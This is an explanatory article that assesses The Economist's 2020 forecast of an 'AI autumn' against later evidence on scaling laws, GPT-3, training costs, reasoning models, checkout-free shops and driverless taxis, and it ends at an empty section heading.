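# The Economist's June 2020 forecast of an "AI autumn"

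## What The Economist argued and forecast in June 2020

*Artificial intelligence and its limits* is a Technology Quarterly, one of the regular themed supplements of The Economist, a British weekly newspaper. Its seven articles on artificial intelligence (AI) appeared online on 11 June 2020 and in the print issue of 13 June. The journalist Tim Cross, who wrote them, argued that the methods behind the AI boom of the 2010s were running into limits and that enthusiasm for them was starting to cool. The downturn he expected, milder than a collapse, became known as an "AI autumn". The forecast met an early test in GPT-3, a language model that the American company OpenAI introduced within weeks of the supplement's publication. GPT-3 led many people to expect further progress from larger models.

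The opening article, Cross's *An understanding of AI’s limitations is starting to sink in*, which ran in print under the headline "Reality check", outlines the whole case. Three more articles cover obstacles to using AI: *For AI, data are harder to come by than you think*, *The cost of training machines is becoming a problem* and *Businesses are finding AI hard to adopt*. *Driverless cars show the limits of today's AI* and *The potential and the pitfalls of medical AI* each cover a single field. The last article, *Humans will add to AI's limitations*, covers what was likely to happen next.

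### Learning from examples, and two earlier winters

A conventional program follows rules that a programmer wrote. In machine learning, the programmer instead supplies thousands or millions of examples, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside a model until its outputs fit them. Deep learning is machine learning with many-layered neural networks, whose structure loosely resembles the wiring of a brain. It produced most of what people meant by "AI" in 2020. Much of it relied on labelled data, which are examples that people have marked with the right answer, such as a scan marked "pneumonia". Some models don't need labels. A language model learns by predicting the next word of a text and comparing its prediction with the actual word, which researchers call self-supervised learning.

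The talk of seasons comes from the field's history. In the mid-1950s the founders of AI thought human-level intelligence was a few years away, or a couple of decades at most. IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence* quotes Marvin Minsky of MIT, who still wrote in 1967 that "within a generation" the problem would be substantially solved. Government funding dried up soon afterwards.

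The closing article of the 2020 report covered this history in more detail, according to Salvador Portilla's Spanish summary for the economics institute of Mexico's national university, *The future. Humans will add to AI's limitations* (2020). The American navy had paid for Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, a 1950s ancestor of today's neural networks, in the hope that it would lead to a machine that could walk, talk and be aware of itself. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that the perceptron could not do certain elementary tasks, and work on neural networks shrank for a decade. In 1973 the British government abandoned nearly all its funding of AI. A second boom, built on formal logic and hand-written rules, ended in another round of cuts. Irving Wladawsky-Berger, a former IBM executive who wrote about the 2020 report that October, dates the two "AI winters" to 1974–1980 and 1987–1993.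 "Winter" is a strong word because both times AI lost funding as well as people's confidence.

### From statistics to disappointment

Cross accepted that machine learning worked. He credited it with search engines, voice assistants, fraud detection and the 2016 defeat of one of the world's best players of the board game Go. He also cited a new antibiotic, the only potent one among 100 molecules that a model had selected for closer study. But he doubted how far such successes would extend, first because of the way the systems learn.

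A trained model has found statistical links between inputs and outputs, but it has no independent understanding of what either means. If the examples contain a misleading pattern, the model will learn that too. *For AI, data are harder to come by than you think* (Portilla, 2020), a summary of the article of that name, describes a program that Amazon built to pick promising job applicants from their CVs. Amazon had trained it on the CVs of people who had got jobs there, and most of the company's employees were men, so the program treated being male as a sign of suitability. Amazon dropped it in 2017. Hiding each applicant's sex would not necessarily have fixed the problem, because hobbies, previous jobs and even telephone area codes can reveal such traits. Other faults of this type are easier to fix. Many facial-recognition programs did worse on black faces than on white ones, probably because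 white faces dominated their training data, and IBM responded by offering developers a more representative set.

AI systems also need a large number of examples. The data for a given task may not exist, or a competitor may own them. Cognilytica, a consultancy, estimates that making data usable takes up 80% of the time in a typical AI project. Portilla reports that one Chinese firm, MBH, employed more than 300,000 people to label images, and that companies spent $1.7bn on labelling in 2019. The expense recurs because the world changes after a model is trained. Facial-recognition systems struggled when people put on masks in the pandemic, and automated logistics systems needed human help with the sudden demand for toilet paper.

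The 2020 report also discussed synthetic data, which developers can generate to supplement real data. It works well for well-defined problems such as fraud detection or credit scoring, and it avoids the privacy laws that cover medical and financial records. But the more complicated the problem, the harder it is to be sure that what a model learns from synthetic data will apply to the real world.

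A model that has learned only from examples has little to guide it when it encounters an edge case, a situation unlike those examples. The 2020 report, in passages quoted by Wladawsky-Berger, attributes this weakness to the statistical nature of deep learning. He adds that the systems are brittle, because slight changes to an input that would not trouble a person can cause errors. Go has fixed rules and a board of 361 points, so a program can train on games close to those it will face, but conditions on a street or in a hospital ward are less predictable. A demonstration in good conditions may therefore reveal very little about how a system will perform in ordinary use, and someone who extrapolates from it will promise too much, too soon. Cross's main examples were self-driving cars, which always seemed close to being safe enough, and radiologists, who were still in short supply years after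 a famous prediction that they would become redundant. Customers and investors who had believed such promises would lose some of their enthusiasm, and he reported that they had begun to.

Cross divided the causes into practical problems and deeper problems with the algorithms. The practical problems were scarce or misleading data, the price of computing power for the newest systems, and the time large organisations need to absorb any new technology, as they did with electricity and later the cloud. He wrote that these problems slowed AI's adoption but did not necessarily reduce its potential. The algorithms produced what he called an "artificial idiot savant", powerful at recognising patterns but weak at reasoning, at generalising from the rules it discovered, and at the all-purpose know-how that researchers call common sense.

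The distinction between practical and deeper obstacles matters for judging the forecast because money and time can overcome practical ones. Expensive labelling, for example, is a reason to expect delays but doesn't imply that some AI applications will never arrive. Three of the seven articles are about practical obstacles, yet the boldest predictions in the 2020 report depend on the deeper ones being real and lasting.

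Another, more mundane explanation for missed deadlines is that companies lacked experience with the problems they took on. In March 2020 AIhub (2020), a website about AI research, published a conversation among seven researchers on whether an AI winter was coming. Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University relayed the view of a colleague in industry that Google's engineers had succeeded quickly with deep learning in speech recognition because they already had 20 years' experience with speech signals and could drop the new method into existing software. Management then asked for things like self-driving cars, which the colleague thought were bound to take longer because companies had neither the experience nor the software. The colleague worried that corporate funding might not last until these projects worked. If this explanation is right, the delays don't show whether deep learning itself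 has a limit.

### What "autumn" meant

The phrase "AI autumn" was in use before Cross wrote. The BBC's *Researchers*, a report of 12 January 2020 on whether the field was about to enter a winter, reported that Noel Sharkey, a professor of AI and robotics at Sheffield University, liked the term and that several other researchers agreed. Some thought "winter" was the wrong word because billions were still flowing in and more breakthroughs were likely. Even so, the mood among those interviewed was subdued. Verena Rieser of Heriot-Watt University spoke of a "general feeling of plateau", and Gary Marcus of New York University said people had come to realise that current techniques could take the field only so far. Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google-owned DeepMind was more hopeful and expected the coming decade to bring renewed efforts at general-purpose AI, partly by building on methods that had already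 succeeded.

In his opening article Cross wrote only of an "autumnal breeze". In Wladawsky-Berger's paraphrase, the closing article said the likely prospect was something like the technology slump that followed the dotcom bubble in the early 2000s, from which the industry recovered within a few years. An autumn like that could be quite painful, since share prices crashed in the dotcom slump and many young companies closed, although the internet kept spreading. Portilla reports that, in the same article, some researchers compared the enthusiasm for deep learning to a stock market just before a bubble bursts, when almost everyone can see that it will burst but nobody can say when.

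Cross ruled out a full winter because AI was already in use everywhere. Michael Littman of Brown University had also said in the AIhub conversation that large-scale use seemed to protect against the worst outcomes. Steve Hanson of Rutgers University, who called himself an optimist, warned that with deep learning going into healthcare, the military and everything else, some of it would fail by chance alone and give the rest a bad name. Oskar von Stryk of the Technical University of Darmstadt noted in the same discussion that "winter" can mean cooler expectations, falling funding or a lack of progress. Cross predicted cooler expectations and slower adoption, and suspected that progress was stalling as well, but he thought a collapse in funding was unlikely.

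The closing article added a non-technical cause of cooling. People might turn against AI because it was good at finding patterns in huge quantities of data about them. Portilla lists some of the evidence. On 5 February 2020 a Dutch court ruled against SyRI, a government system that combined data from many departments to detect tax and benefit fraud, because the state had not struck a proper balance with citizens' privacy. In a Chinese survey, 74% of respondents were unhappy with the growing use of facial recognition. The article expected voters and their representatives in democracies to impose limits beyond the technical ones. Sabine Hauert of the University of Bristol had put a similar idea to her colleagues at AIhub, but Hanson thought a backlash was more likely to come from a shift in corporate funding or the spectacular failure of an overhyped product.

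### The claims and their hedges

The predictions in the opening article differ a good deal in how firmly Cross put them, and nearly all of them lack a date.

| Subject | Cross's wording | Date or measure |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental limits on what AI can do | They hold "without another breakthrough" | None |
| Self-driving cars | They "may never arrive at all" | None |
| Chatbots and personal assistants | Shallow understanding "will limit how useful they can become" | None |
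| Fears that AI will make radiologists or lorry drivers obsolete, or threaten human survival | They "seem overblown" | None |
| Forecasts of extra output the size of China's economy | They "look implausible" | $16trn by 2030, a forecast by the consultancy PwC |
| Another full-blown winter | "Unlikely" | None |
| A milder cooling | A breeze "is picking up" | None |

Only the claim about output has a number and a deadline, and both come from the forecasters Cross was criticising. On self-driving cars, he came closest to giving a measure when he said they were not yet safe enough for everyday streets. The claim about jobs is easy to satisfy, because an occupation can lose much of its work without becoming obsolete. Cross used his firmest verb, "will", about chatbots, but he named no task that they would remain unable to do. The only year given for the cooling itself came from Svetlana Sicular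 of Gartner, a research firm, who told him that 2020 could be when AI started down the far side of the "hype cycle", Gartner's chart of how excitement about a technology rises and falls.

The phrase "without another breakthrough" opens the paragraph that contains the claims about cars, chatbots, jobs and output, but it is unclear how many of them it qualifies. *Artificial intelligence and its limits* (cristobalrn, 2020), another of the Mexican summaries, applied it to the predictions about jobs and output. If it qualifies all the claims, a defender of the 2020 report could answer any later success by calling whatever produced it a breakthrough, which seems too generous to the report. Cross thought the trouble lay in the algorithms themselves, because they are statistical pattern recognisers, so a breakthrough in his sense ought to be a different kind of method. Large gains from bigger versions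 of the same method would count against him.

### How readers took it

Responses in 2020 were few and mostly friendly. Tech Brew's *Despite Tech Challenges, AI Is Not Experiencing a "Winter" in 2020* (2020), a newsletter item of 15 June, called the articles "compelling" and granted that the pace of advance might be slowing. It argued against a winter because big companies were still making deals and the American and Chinese governments still treated AI as a security priority, which hardly contradicts Cross. *AI autumn is coming*, a short note from the law firm Reed Smith, suggested that the lull might give policymakers more time to get regulation right. Before the 2020 report came out, one commenter under Slashdot's *Are We on the Cusp of an 'AI Winter'?* (2020), a discussion of the BBC story, had thought "AI Autumn" about right because too many people already used the technology for a crash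 like that of the 1980s.

The reader cristobalrn compared the 2020 report with the view of the technologist Kai-Fu Lee, who held that the great discoveries in AI had already happened and that an age of implementation had begun. Citing the report, cristobalrn argued that implementation was proving harder than people had thought. Wladawsky-Berger repeated the list of limits without disputing any of them. None of these readers raised the possibility that existing methods might overcome the limits with only more data and computing power.

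## Whether larger models would keep improving: GPT-3, training costs and reasoning

The argument that more data and computing power might be enough was already in print when Cross wrote, and his supplement cited a version of it. *A reality check on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a blog post that quotes the supplement at length, includes its account of "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by Richard Sutton of the University of Alberta and DeepMind. Sutton argued that attempts to build human understanding into computers had rarely worked. Most progress had come from using more computing power, which kept getting cheaper because of Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. The scaling hypothesis, a bolder and less popular view, held that intelligence itself might emerge from simple networks trained on enough varied data.

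The same post quotes the 2020 report's reasons for doubt. Christopher Manning of Stanford University pointed out that language models learn only from text or speech, whereas a baby also learns from tone of voice, its parents' gaze and a physical world it can attach words to. If text lacks something essential, more text won't supply it. The two camps therefore expected different results from a much larger model trained in the same way.

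### Training without labels

Much of the 2020 report's concern about data was the cost of labelling. Self-supervised learning avoids most of that cost because nobody has to write down the answers, which are already in the text. Given the words "the cat sat on the", a model assigns a probability to every possible next word. The training procedure then looks up the word that followed in the text and adjusts the parameters (the model's internal numbers) to make that word a little more probable.

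GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To label that many examples by hand, each of the 300,000 workers at MBH, the Chinese labelling firm, would have had to supply a million answers.

But in 2020 the standard practice was still to "fine-tune" a model trained on raw text by training it further on thousands of labelled examples of a single task. OpenAI wanted to know whether a large enough model could do without fine-tuning.

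### The scaling law

It had some reason to expect so. In January 2020 Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, reported on models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. They measured each model's loss, which is its average surprise at the next token: the negative logarithm of the probability it had given to the token that came next. When neither data nor compute (the amount of calculation) held a model back, its loss followed a simple formula:

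L(N) = (Nc / N)^0.076

Here N is the number of parameters and Nc is a constant, which cancels out when comparing two models. GPT-2, released in 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-3 has 175 billion, about 117 times as many. Since 117 to the power −0.076 is about 0.70, the formula predicts that GPT-3's loss would be about 30% lower than GPT-2's. This probably overstates the improvement a little, because GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two tokens of text per parameter, so limits on data and compute raised its loss somewhat.

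A 30% fall in loss, from 3.0 to 2.1 for example, more than doubles the average (strictly, the geometric average) probability that a model assigns to the correct token, from about 5% to about 12%.

The returns diminish, though. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that each doubling of size or data takes only a few percent off the loss. By the formula above, halving the loss would take about 9,000 times as many parameters, or a million times as much compute, for which the exponent is 0.050. A sceptic could fairly call that a terrible return. Optimists were encouraged because the trend was smooth and showed no sign of bending.

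Kaplan and colleagues expected the trend to end eventually, because language is partly unpredictable and the loss therefore can't reach zero. Their equations also contradicted one another at around a trillion parameters and 10,000 petaflop/s-days of compute (a petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations a second for a day). They thought the trend would break there or earlier, but the estimate could be off by a factor of ten either way. By their rule of six operations per parameter per token, training GPT-3 took about 3,600 petaflop/s-days, so the optimists' own paper put a possible ceiling at about three times GPT-3's compute. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, still describes such laws as local fits to data, not universal theorems.

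The formula also doesn't predict whether a lower loss would make a model better at useful tasks, which was what people most wanted to know. Kaplan and colleagues left that question open, but suggested that smooth gains in loss might hide sudden changes in ability.

### GPT-3 and its results

In May 2020, the month before Cross's articles appeared, Brown, Mann and colleagues described GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. GPT-3's design was almost the same as GPT-2's. They trained eight models, the smallest with 125 million parameters, mostly on filtered web pages, with some books and Wikipedia. They then tested the models without fine-tuning, so the parameters did not change. In the "few-shot" tests, the input contained a description of the task or some worked examples, typically 10 to 100, followed by a new case to complete.

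| Test | GPT-3, few-shot | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying the last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 86.4% | 68.0%, previous best |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 71.2% | 68.0%, a fine-tuned system that could look things up |
| Analogies from a college entrance exam | 65.2% | 57%, average applicant |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to (Winogrande) | 77.7% | 94.0%, people |
| School reading comprehension (RACE, high-school level) | 46.8% | 90.0%, previous best |
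| Judging whether a word has the same sense in two sentences (WiC) | 49.4% | 50%, guessing |

The arithmetic results are the most relevant to the dispute with Cross. Although nobody had trained GPT-3 to do sums, it got every two-digit addition right and 80% of three-digit ones, but only about a tenth of five-digit ones. The next largest model, with 13 billion parameters, got two-digit sums right only about half the time. To check whether the model had memorised the answers, Brown and colleagues searched the training text for their 2,000 three-digit addition problems and found 17. Many of the wrong answers came from failing to carry a one, which suggests that the model was attempting the calculation.

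The loss stayed close to the predicted line over a further hundredfold increase in compute. Some researchers had concluded that adding hardware and data was not the way forward, because a recent doubling of model size had raised scores on the LAMBADA benchmark by only 1.5 points. GPT-3 then beat the previous best score on LAMBADA by 18 points. This was a good test of the two positions because the critics had made their argument before GPT-3's result was known.

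GPT-3 also had the weaknesses that Cross attributed to such systems. Brown and colleagues noted trouble with everyday physics, such as whether cheese will melt in a fridge. Long passages lost coherence or contradicted themselves. Some failures were partly due to how testers worded their prompts. Better wording later raised the score on word senses above 70%, so a low score in 2020 was weak evidence of what the model could not do.

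Cross's opening article does not mention GPT-3, understandably, since the paper was only weeks old and few outsiders could yet try the model. OpenAI opened a private test to selected developers that summer, and opinion quickly divided. MIT Technology Review headlined its article *OpenAI’s new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good—and completely mindless*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's co-founder, called the hype "way too much" and the model "just a very early glimpse". Tyler Cowen, an economist, thought it a contender for the most newsworthy event of 2020, even with the pandemic, in a column he reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *That was then, this is now*. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) describes a workshop where researchers found it remarkable that scaling alone had produced such abilities, and several expected still larger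 models to do better.

### What training would cost

Even if larger models kept improving, they might become too expensive to train, because they needed more and more computing power while Moore's law was fading. *Computing hardware. The cost of training machines is becoming a problem* (The Economist, 2020), as summarised in Spanish by cristobalrn, cited OpenAI's finding that the compute used for the most advanced systems rose 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, doubling every three and a half months. It also cited University of Massachusetts Amherst research that put the cost of training one language system at about $3m. Facebook's head of AI had said that electricity for one of the company's most complex models cost several million dollars.

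The $3m figure is misleading. It matches only one entry in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019), for an architecture search, in which a program tries many designs to find a good one. The search took as many training steps as about 3,000 ordinary runs of the basic model. Strubell and colleagues estimated that it would cost $0.9m–3.2m on graphics chips, but only $44,000–147,000 on Google's specialised ones. Training GPT-2 once cost $13,000–43,000. Research does take more than one run, and they calculated that developing one of their own systems had involved 4,789 training jobs. Still, the 2020 report overstated the cost of training a single large model, perhaps by a factor of 70 or more, and so made the room for growth look much smaller than it was.

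The growth rate was the more worrying part of the argument. If $3m had doubled every three and a half months for another six years, a training run in mid-2026 would have cost about $4.7trn, roughly the annual output of Germany. With a doubling time of 3.4 months, it would have cost $7trn. These sums assume that the price of computing stays constant, but even with cheaper chips the trend had to slow down.

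Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020) made the most careful version of this case a month after Cross, in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*. They collected 1,058 papers and compared the accuracy of models with the compute they used. In image recognition, compute rose with roughly the ninth power of performance, so halving the error rate took about 500 times as much. Even on their more optimistic projection, cutting errors to 5% on ImageNet, the standard test, would take 100,000 times more compute. They concluded that progress along current lines was "rapidly becoming economically, technically, and environmentally unsustainable" and that further progress would need far more efficient methods.

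They were right that the growth rate could not last. Much of the earlier rise had come from using more chips. A leading image model used two graphics chips in 2012, and one in 2019 used about 1,000 of Google's chips. A company can make that jump quickly while its budgets are small, but it can't keep repeating it. By 2022 Google's language model PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, cost more than $10m to train, according to The Economist's *Artificial intelligence’s new frontier*. That was at least 230 times the cost of GPT-2 about three years earlier, whereas OpenAI's trend would have implied more than 1,000 times. In the same year Nvidia executives were talking about models that would cost $1bn, which is still a tiny fraction of $4.7trn.

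Progress continued partly because developers learned to get more out of each calculation. Thompson and colleagues estimated that three years of better algorithms were worth a tenfold increase in compute. A later correction to the scaling laws also helped. Kaplan and colleagues had advised spending most of any extra compute on bigger models. DeepMind's Chinchilla study of 2022 found that the amount of training text should grow about as fast as the model, which meant that models like GPT-3 were too big for their training data. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) notes that the Chinchilla team counted all of a model's parameters, while Kaplan and colleagues left out those that represent vocabulary and word position.

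The cost forecasts also overlooked that a general model spreads its training bill over thousands of uses. Thompson and colleagues studied improvements on one benchmark at a time, and a huge bill is hard to justify for a single benchmark. The cost article was more accurate when it predicted that expensive training would favour big companies. Two years later Jack Clark of Anthropic, an AI company, was warning that institutions could "no longer keep up", and Stanford was still campaigning for the public research cloud that the 2020 article had described.

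### The Economist changes its mind

On 11 June 2022, exactly two years after the supplement appeared online, The Economist put AI on its cover. In its leader, the newspaper wrote that the rising cost of training had "prompted worries that the technique was reaching its limits", but did not mention that it had raised those worries itself. It added that ever-larger models were still unlocking new abilities, and that "nobody knows where the limit lies".

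The accompanying briefing, The Economist's *Huge “foundation models” are turbo-charging AI progress* (2022), described a widespread belief that adding parameters was reaching diminishing returns, and said that "the reverse was true". This slightly overstated the case, because returns measured in loss had always diminished, as the scaling law requires. People were surprised by how much more models could do after a modest fall in loss. GPT-3 could write simple computer code, and PaLM could explain jokes.

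The reversal was nearly complete on two points. In 2020 Cross had written that language systems produced a "shallow appearance of understanding, without the reality". The 2022 leader described an imitation of human comprehension that "whatever the philosophers may say, looks a lot like the real thing". Cross had also found forecasts of a huge economic effect implausible, but in 2022 The Economist thought that the breadth of enthusiasm helped to make them "look plausible".

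### Testing for shallow understanding

It may be impossible to test whether a program "really" understands anything. But Cross drew a practical conclusion from his view, that shallowness would limit how useful language systems could become. One critic of GPT-3, quoted in an August 2020 update to *A reality check on Artificial Intelligence*, made the idea easier to test. The critic said that the model had no internal representation of what words mean, and so was "at a loss" when faced with anything the internet's text had not prepared it for.

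Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 on invented word puzzles that were unlikely to appear in its training text, though they could not rule it out. In one, they put a random punctuation mark or space between the letters of a word and asked the model to recover the word. GPT-3 succeeded 66.9% of the time after 100 worked examples, against about 8% without any, so it seems to have picked up the task from the examples. It could also use an invented word in a sentence after seeing a single definition. It did worse on harder puzzles, solving only 15.1% of anagrams in which just the first and last letters stayed in place, and none of the models they tested could reverse a word. Brown and colleagues thought that GPT-3 probably learned puzzles like these during testing, but must have learned translation in training.

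The critics had better evidence from tasks that involve comparing two sentences, such as judging whether one implies the other, though size helped even there. On one set of problems chosen to be hard for language models, smaller versions of GPT-3 did no better than guessing, while the full-size model closed almost half the gap between guessing and the best system's score.

Language models were still shallow in some ways in 2022. According to The Economist's leader that year, a model asked who won the Nobel prize for physics in 1625 might name Galileo, although the prize did not exist until 1901. But Cross's prediction was about usefulness, and the evidence was already beginning to contradict it. According to The Economist's briefing, programmers with access to Copilot, a coding assistant based on GPT-3, were using it for a third of their code in the most important programming languages.

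### Whether reasoning models were the "breakthrough"

OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, is the most likely candidate for the breakthrough that Cross's forecast allowed for. It was the first reasoning model, a kind of model that writes out its working before it answers. Developers train these models by reinforcement learning, which rewards attempts that succeed, for instance by reaching the right answer to a mathematics problem. The models can therefore learn from their own attempts as well as from text that people have written.

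This is arguably a new method. Brown and colleagues warned in 2020 that scaling up pure prediction would probably hit limits and need "augmentation with a different approach".

But Brown and colleagues had suggested reinforcement learning as one of the additions in the same paragraph, and DeepMind had already used it in the Go program that Cross praised. The technique was known, but it needed a language model good enough to benefit from it. Reasoning models are still deep neural networks that first learn by predicting text, the kind of statistical method that Cross thought inadequate. They also arrived in 2024, so they cannot explain the abilities that impressed The Economist in 2022. The newspaper called the 2022 models a "breakthrough", but it traced the conceptual advance to a network design that researchers at Google and the University of Toronto had published in 2017, three years before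 Cross wrote that another breakthrough was needed.

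## Whether AI could cope with the physical world: shops, self-driving cars and medical scans

OpenAI could collect GPT-3's training text from the web, but Amazon had no such supply of data when it set out to build shops without checkouts. Mistakes in the physical world are also more serious, since a car that misjudges a pedestrian can kill someone, while a chatbot's wrong word seldom hurts anyone. Success with language was therefore weak evidence that AI could cope with shops, cars and hospitals, Cross's other main examples.

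### Amazon's shops without checkouts

Customers enter an Amazon Go shop with an app, take what they want and leave. Cameras and other sensors track the items, and Amazon charges the customer afterwards. The software has to follow people who disappear behind other shoppers, and charge parents if their child drops something into the family basket.

To learn all this, the software needed videos of people browsing, picking things up and putting them back. Public datasets held thousands of labelled pictures for standard tasks, but nothing like this, according to Cross's article on data. Amazon's staff shopped in test versions of the stores, but could not cover all the ways a person might take a product and then change their mind. So Amazon used graphics software to create virtual shoppers, and put them in hard or unusual situations that the real videos lacked. Simulation also saves labelling by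 hand, because the program that draws the scene already has a record of which item the shopper took.

Amazon had 26 Go shops in 2020 and was offering the technology to other retailers. In 2024 it began removing the system from its larger Fresh supermarkets. The Information, a technology news site, reported that workers in India had reviewed about 70% of sales in 2022. Amazon disputed this and said the workers mainly labelled data to improve the system. In January 2026 Amazon announced that it would close all its Go and Fresh shops, though it still supplies the technology to more than 360 sites run by other businesses.

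This is a mixed result for Cross. Other businesses pay for the technology, so it evidently works in some shops. But a stadium kiosk selling a few snacks is easier to automate than a supermarket, and the technology still needs human labellers, as he had warned. The closures are probably better evidence about Amazon's record as a grocer than about AI.

Cross also cited Cognilytica's forecast that spending on data labelling would rise from $1.7bn in 2019 to $4.1bn by 2024, or about 19% a year. Grand View Research, a market-research firm, later estimated the 2024 market at about $3.8bn. Its figure includes data collection, so the two are only loosely comparable, but the forecast seems to have been roughly right.

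Data labelling changed more than the forecasters expected. Ron Schmelzer of Cognilytica had said that labellers did not need to master a subject, and that amateurs could learn to spot fractures and tumours almost as well as doctors. Self-supervised learning then removed the need to label most text. But chatbot companies began paying people to write good answers and to rank the models' own. They increasingly wanted programmers, lawyers and doctors to do this.

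### Edge cases on the road

*Road block*, Cross's article on self-driving cars, begins with the closure of Starsky Robotics, a San Francisco company that made self-driving lorries. In June 2019 Starsky sent a driverless lorry 9.4 miles along the Florida Turnpike, according to Produce Blue Book, a trade publication. The company shut down in March 2020 after failing to raise money. Its founder, Stefan Seltz-Axmacher, gave several reasons, including a recession in trucking and investors who preferred new features to safety work, but he mainly blamed the technology. He said people had expected the last 10% of the problem to be harder than the first 90%, but not "ten thousand times harder".

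The last part is so hard partly because edge cases can be common as a group even though there is almost no data on any one of them. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of odd event on the road, and each happens once in 100 million miles. A car will meet one of them every 10,000 miles on average, which is less than a typical American drives in a year. Yet a fleet that has driven 100 million miles will have encountered each kind only about once.

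Rodney Brooks, an Australian roboticist, told Cross that deep learning could not cope with such events because it is statistical. Cross's examples included an escaped horse, a light aircraft landing on a highway and a man running out in a chicken suit. Brooks's earlier essay, *Edge Cases For Self Driving Cars*, gives less exotic and perhaps more troubling examples. On the narrow one-way streets near his home in Massachusetts, a driver stuck behind a rubbish truck should take the first side street, because the truck will keep stopping, but a driver behind a delivery van should wait. Brooks once had to drive the wrong way down a one-way street because roadworks had closed the only legal way out of a junction, a situation in which an empty car would have to decide for itself whether to break the law.

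Missy Cummings, who ran a laboratory on humans and autonomy at Duke University, said people handle such cases with "top-down" reasoning, using what they know about the world when their senses give them unclear or incomplete information. She argued that AI systems mostly lacked this ability, and that this was "a scientific reason" why current technology would not reach full self-driving. She thought small delivery vehicles, or cars confined to places like airports and retirement villages, were more realistic.

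Cross's claim that a handful of stickers could make a car mistake a stop sign for a 45mph speed limit is weaker than it sounds. In the experiment he was describing, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues (2018) used an algorithm to position the stickers so that they would fool one particular sign-reading network. The network misread the sign in about 85% of the frames filmed from a moving car, which is good evidence that it did not recognise signs the way people do. But stickers rarely land in those positions by chance, and the experiment tested the network without the rest of a self-driving car's equipment.

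Cross was also more pessimistic than some of the sceptics. Brooks expected that within many of his readers' lifetimes driverless cars would arrive and human driving would probably disappear. The Economist had written eight months earlier, in a leader reprinted as Star Tribune's *So where are all those driverless cars?* (2019), that "few doubt that a completely autonomous car is possible in principle". The claim that such cars "may never arrive at all" was new in June 2020.

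### Driverless taxis since 2020

*Road block* also makes a claim that was already out of date. Cross wrote that the few firms carrying passengers, among them Alphabet's subsidiary Waymo, relied on human safety drivers. Most of Waymo's cars did have them, but during 2019 the company had started giving some customers rides with nobody at the wheel in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, as Brooks (2021) acknowledges in *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01*. Waymo opened its driverless service there to the public in October 2020, four months after the supplement appeared.

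Brooks refused to count this as a driverless taxi service. Waymo still had remote overseers and would not say whether each looked after more than one car. He said Waymo was aiming for only 100 rides a week by the end of that year.

The next setbacks seemed to support him. In August 2023 California's regulator let Waymo and its rival Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, run paid services all over San Francisco at any hour. Within a week, a car got stuck in wet concrete and about ten others stalled in a busy street after losing contact with their remote staff. In *Face it, self-driving cars still haven’t earned their stripes*, Marcus took this as proof that edge cases remained unsolved and that every supposedly driverless car still needed a "nanny".

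That October a human driver in San Francisco knocked a woman into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is sensible after most collisions, but not with a person trapped underneath, so this was the kind of edge case Brooks and Cummings had in mind. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024.

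Waymo says it gave 15 million rides in 2025, more than three times as many as the year before (Waymo, 2026). Its weekly total rose from 250,000 in April 2025 to 500,000 in March 2026, according to FutureSearch. By October 2026 it was operating in 15 American cities and preparing to open in London and Tokyo, according to *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026). In China, Baidu's Apollo Go service was already giving about 250,000 fully driverless rides a week in October 2025.

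Growth has since slowed. Claims Journal's *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026) describes Waymo's goal in February, but in mid-November a spokesperson still gave the number only as "over half a million". Waymo had stopped using freeways for more than two months that summer.

Waymo's safety figures are harder to dismiss. The company compares its crashes over 271 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, with those of human drivers in the same five metropolitan areas.

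| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| Anyone injured | 0.67 | 3.77 |
| An airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 |

Waymo's cars were in about three crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, while human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. Waymo did the analysis itself, which calls for some caution, but it used crash reports that federal rules require it to file and that outsiders can check. Its most debatable step was to raise the human injury rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that people never report to the police. Without that step, Waymo's injury rate would still be about 74% lower than the human rate. Deaths are too rare for a firm comparison, since American drivers would cause only about three fatal crashes over that distance.

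In 2019 The Economist had objected that Waymo was testing on Phoenix's wide, sunny streets, some of the easiest in the world. The figures for individual cities weaken this objection. Human drivers have injury crashes more than three times as often in San Francisco as in Phoenix, but Waymo's rate is only about a fifth higher in San Francisco (0.67 per million miles against 0.56). The figures don't show how well Waymo copes with snow, because none of the five areas gets much of it.

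Tesla has a much shorter record. In April 2019 its boss, Elon Musk, promised a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. Brooks correctly predicted zero. Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026) recounts that Tesla's service began in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen cars, each with a safety monitor on board. Fortune (2026) calculated a rate of about one crash every 57,000 miles. Waymo reported one collision per 166,000 miles in California in the third quarter of 2026, counting any contact, however minor. The comparison is rough because the reporting rules differ.

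James (2026), in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*, reports that Tesla's robotaxis had driven more than a million miles without safety monitors by 3 September 2026, up from 380,000 in late July. Moon (2026), in *Tesla starts offering Cybercab robotaxi rides*, reports that Tesla also began offering rides in September in the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel. Waymo drives a million miles in California roughly every three days.

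### How much the cars still depend on people

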